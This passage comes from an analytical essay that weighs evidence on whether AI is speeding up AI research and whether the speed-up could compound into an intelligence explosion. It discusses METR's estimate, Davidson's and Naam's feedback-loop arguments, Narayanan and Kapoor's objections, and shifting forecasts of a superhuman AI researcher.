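| Overall speed-up due to AI | Speed-up in methods | Rise in labour if labour is half of research input | Rise in labour if it is a third |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3× | 1.6× | 2.6× | 4× |
| 1.7× | 2.4× | 6× | 14× |
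| 2× | 3× | 9× | 27× |

The first row roughly matches METR's estimate with all developers included, if AI caused 80% of the acceleration. The inference also assumes that a point on the index always represents the same proportional gain in effective compute. If a few new training methods raised test scores more than they raised anything else, all the figures would be too high.

Cotra means that each researcher works as if they had ten days for every day that passes outside, which is very different from giving each one nine assistants. In Davidson and Houlden's model, a company would need about 46 times as many researchers to match a tenfold gain in speed, because people working side by side duplicate effort. Cotra doubts that any amount of hiring could have sped up Anthropic's research this much.

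Cotra notes in support that Anthropic's staff informally report a twelvefold gain from using internal models, but this is weak evidence. METR (2026) had itself criticised a survey in Anthropic's February risk report for its small sample, coarse questions and framing, and noted that earlier research had found it hard to get well-calibrated answers to such surveys. The staff's guess matches an estimate built on several uncertain inputs, but that does little to confirm either figure.

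OpenAI's figures suggest a gain well below tenfold, at least at OpenAI. If agents did 46% of the work without taking any human time and people did the rest at their old speed, researchers would get through their work less than twice as fast. Even if agents did 79%, researchers would be less than five times as fast. The actual gain could be larger, because a failed attempt can still save time and agents can run analyses that nobody would otherwise have bothered with. Anthropic may also be further ahead.

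### Whether the acceleration will compound

A doubled pace of research doesn't show that the pace will keep rising. A company that buys better microscopes also does research faster, but its research doesn't improve the microscopes. For progress to compound, better AI has to speed up research enough to outweigh the growing difficulty of finding new ideas.

By the rough calculation above, a tenfold rise in labour would have to become about a fiftyfold rise a year later for Anthropic to keep improving its methods at 2.5 times the old rate. Progress accelerates if AI's contribution grows more than fivefold a year and slows if it grows less, even though AI does more of the research every month.

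A tenfold gain means that AI does 90% of the work researchers used to do, and a fiftyfold gain means that it does 98%. To go from tenfold to fiftyfold within a year, AI would have to take over four-fifths of the remaining human work. That could happen quickly if the remaining work is mostly checking and instructing agents that are becoming more reliable. It could take much longer if the remaining work is deciding which of many expensive experiments to run.

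Tom Davidson considered what METR's result implies for the loop in *Updates from METR report* (Davidson, 2026), which divides it into three stages:

- **From better AI to more research labour.** A moderate rise in test scores seems to have brought a large rise in useful labour. Davidson found this stage much stronger than expected.
- **From more labour to more research.** Progress sped up although the growth of computation did not. This rules out the view that a shortage of experiments would cancel nearly all the benefit of extra labour, but a shortage could still become serious later.
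- **From more research to better AI.** Some of the recent acceleration probably came from AI becoming easier to improve, for example through the new reward training, so this stage looks slightly stronger too.

The second point depends on how large the speed-up was. In the earlier example with an elasticity of substitution of 0.5, no amount of extra labour could more than double research effort. If AI has made overall progress 1.7 times as fast, methods are improving about 2.4 times as fast, which is impossible in that example. But if overall progress is only 1.3 times as fast, methods need to improve only 1.6 times as fast, which a fourfold rise in labour would achieve. METR's central estimate is therefore evidence against a severe compute bottleneck, but the lower end of its range is compatible with one.

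Davidson also observed that doubts like nostalgebraist's don't remove all the evidence for a strong loop. Someone who thinks AI did little to cause the acceleration needs another explanation, and the most likely one is that research effort turned into progress more easily than people had thought. That would support the third stage. However, a new training method may bring a burst of easy gains that does not last.

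Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR found no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration over the next year. This could be the assessment's most important finding for the research route, but Anthropic redacted the analysis behind it. Davidson concluded that the evidence favours accelerating progress but is not overwhelming, and that it "still could go either way".

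Davidson expects full automation to make AI progress two to three times as fast, even without compounding. If getting from AGI to superintelligence would take six years at the old rate, it would then take two or three.

### Naam's estimate of the loop

Ramez Naam had reached a more sceptical conclusion six weeks before METR's report. *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (Naam, 2026) argued that the self-improvement loop would have to be roughly five to ten times stronger to sustain itself, "let alone run away". Naam thought that real research was much harder than benchmarks, that impressive gains in test scores came with sharply diminishing returns, and that keeping up the pace took exponentially more resources. He also cited OpenAI's data as a sign that the loop was weak.

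A simple model allows a rough comparison with METR's result, though it isn't Naam's own. Suppose that human effort and new chips would produce progress at a rate $g_0$ by themselves, and that each unit of progress improves AI researchers enough to add another $k$ units. The extra progress improves them again, so the total rate is

$$g = g_0\,(1 + k + k^2 + \dots) = \frac{g_0}{1-k}$$

as long as $k$ is below 1. At 1, the loop sustains itself, just as the neutrons did in Yudkowsky's comparison with a reactor. A loop that needs to be five to ten times stronger has a $k$ of 0.1 to 0.2, which would make progress 11% to 25% faster than it would be without AI's help.

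METR's central estimate implies that AI has sped up progress by about 70%, which gives a $k$ of about 0.4. On this model, the loop would need to be about 2.4 times stronger to sustain itself. If AI caused four-fifths of the acceleration across METR's range of 1.3 to 3, the loop would need to be 1.6 to 5 times stronger. So Naam's estimate agrees with METR's only at the lowest end.

However, this comparison can't show that the loop is too weak to run away. The formula assumes that the loop has settled into a steady pace, so it gives a $k$ below 1 for any finite speed-up. Even a runaway loop would pass through 1.7 times the old pace of progress as it accelerated, and a single measurement at that moment would look the same. The strength of the loop may also change as AI becomes able to do kinds of research that it can't do now.

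In support of his argument, Naam wrote that there were no signs of acceleration, but METR later found one at the company with the highest-scoring models. He and Cotra agree that AI has to keep improving just to maintain the pace of progress. Cotra infers that AI must already be helping enormously, while Naam infers that much of its future help will go toward maintaining that pace. Both inferences are sound, and which matters more depends on how fast AI's contribution grows.

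Naam accepts that he could be wrong and notes that forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI. The blogger Noah Smith, who published the essay, was agnostic about an intelligence explosion. He doubted that the dispute matters much in practice, because he thought AI would probably soon be far better than humans at most things anyway. This is a fair point about whether superintelligence will follow AGI. Naam, too, expects AI to progress extremely fast by the standards of almost any other technology.

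### From delegated tasks to an explosion

The figures from OpenAI and Anthropic describe AI doing tasks that people gave it. To get from there to an intelligence explosion, several further things have to be true:

1. The completed tasks have to save researchers time, after they have written the instructions and checked the work.
2. The time saved has to speed up whatever limits progress, rather than lengthen the queue for chips.
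3. Faster research has to produce better models, not just higher scores on the tests that researchers use.
4. Those models have to be better at research by more than enough to offset the growing difficulty.
5. This has to continue for many generations.

The evidence for the first two at Anthropic is now fairly good, if METR is right about AI's share. The third is uncertain because METR measured only well-specified tasks. The evidence for the fourth covers less than a year, and there is none for the fifth.

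The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor have given a general reason to expect such chains to break. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they argued that AI will change the world over decades, much as electricity and the internet did. In their view, the pace depends on how fast people and organisations turn new AI methods into useful products and adopt them, rather than on how fast the methods are invented. They also argued that tools, including AI, extend human ability beyond its biological limits, so AI alone should be compared with humans who use AI.

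Slow adoption is a strong reason to expect AI's economic effects to lag behind its abilities. It is a much weaker objection to the research route, because AI companies adopt their own models at once, and OpenAI's researchers use $2,400 worth a day. The point about tools is a better objection, because AI's contribution at Anthropic has so far come from people working with it. But it gets weaker as people do less of the work. A person who reads one summary a day from a thousand agents has better tools than before, but most of the ability is in the agents.

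Narayanan and Kapoor also predicted that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained humans at forecasting events such as elections, because people's forecasts are already nearly as accurate as chance allows. The professional forecasters' tie with the best bots in summer 2026 is consistent with this, though another year of results would be a stronger test. If they are right, in some domains no amount of research will give AI a large advantage over humans. AI research is unlikely to be one of these domains, since its methods have been improving severalfold every year.

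Patel's argument that AI research needs measurable results more than theories or good questions is a reason to expect the chain to hold for longer. He is right that AI research has clear scores, but they are expensive to obtain. A laboratory can test a thousand ideas on small models but only a handful at the scale of its best model, and some ideas that work on small models fail on large ones. Davidson also raises the opposite possibility, that some of the best methods work only at large scale, so small experiments would never find them. This makes it very valuable to be able to guess which ideas deserve a large experiment, an ability often called research taste and close to what Ord meant by asking good questions.

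OpenAI's success rates don't depend simply on whether the work can be checked, either. The code that serves models to users is about as easy to test as anything in AI research, since it either returns the right output quickly or doesn't, yet its success rate was much the lower of the two. Being able to check an answer helps with training, but other things evidently also make a task easy.

### How opinion has moved

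In 2012 and 2013, long before there was any data on the step from AGI to superintelligence, Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom surveyed 170 people about it, including 29 of the hundred most-cited AI researchers. They asked how likely it was that AI, once it could do most professions as well as a typical human, would greatly surpass every human in most professions within two years and within thirty. The median answers were 10% and 75%. Among the most-cited researchers, they were 5% and 50%.

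The larger 2023 survey by Grace and colleagues, whose medians were 10% and 60%, also asked about an argument for an intelligence explosion. In this argument, AI does nearly all research, and the feedback makes technological progress more than ten times faster within five years. About half of those asked gave the argument at least a roughly even chance of being correct. This is surprisingly high next to the 10% median, even allowing for the longer period and the different outcome. Many respondents had probably not thought much about the subject, so the wording may have influenced them.

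METR's report changed some forecasts within days. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) forecast that a "superhuman AI researcher" would probably arrive during 2027 if nobody deliberately slowed down. By then, a company would rather have only AI researchers than only the world's best human researchers. They also gave a 35% to 65% chance that AI would be able to automate all white-collar work before 2028. They calculated that AI's speedup of progress was five months ahead of *AI 2027*, a well-known scenario of how automated research could lead to superintelligence. One of them, Daniel Kokotajlo, co-wrote that scenario.

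The group was reacting to a large surprise. Less than three months earlier, even in its most aggressive forecast, it had put the chance that AI would be speeding up progress 1.7-fold by November at under 4%. Other informed people had also expected less. According to Mowshowitz, the AI forecaster Ryan Greenblatt had predicted a 1.15- to 1.3-fold speed-up for the year.

Most of the new forecasts extend a recent trend, and they agree fairly well:

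| Method | Date of a superhuman AI researcher |
|---|---|
| The old model, keeping only runs with a 1.7-fold speed-up in November 2026 | February 2027 (median) |
| Recent improvement in AI's research judgement continues | July or September 2027 |
| Anthropic's figures for automated tasks continue | Late 2027 |
| Growth in self-reported gains in labour continues | Mid-2028 |

The agreement is less impressive than it looks, because all four rely on data from one company, and two use METR's estimate or the same index. The first also has a particular weakness. When a model gave an outcome less than a 4% chance and its users keep only the runs in which it happened, they are left with the most extreme settings, which go on to predict extreme results. If the true speed-up is really 1.4, the method turns a measurement error into an early date. (The group found that dates moved later when it also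 required a smaller speed-up in May.)

When a measurement is surprising and uncertain, it is better to move part of the way towards it. Someone who expected 1.2 and now sees an estimate of 1.7, which could easily be 1.3, should probably settle somewhere between 1.2 and 1.7. Lifland and colleagues did weigh the results against other evidence, and they list possible reasons why their model failed, without reaching firm conclusions.

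By late November, well-informed people still disagreed widely about how likely an intelligence explosion was. Erdil, who had estimated the returns parameter from chess and other software in a 2024 study with two colleagues, put the chance of one before 2029 at about 20%, while Kokotajlo put it at over 50%.

Each of these numbers combines a judgement about whether AI will take over AI research in time with one about whether progress will then keep accelerating. If the chance of continued acceleration is 50%, as Forethought had estimated for software alone, Erdil's 20% implies a 40% chance that AI takes over the research in time. Kokotajlo's estimate is above 50%, the most that even odds of acceleration would allow, so he must think acceleration is more likely than not once AI does the research. The two may therefore disagree about how strongly AI research would speed itself up, as well as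 about when AI will take it over.
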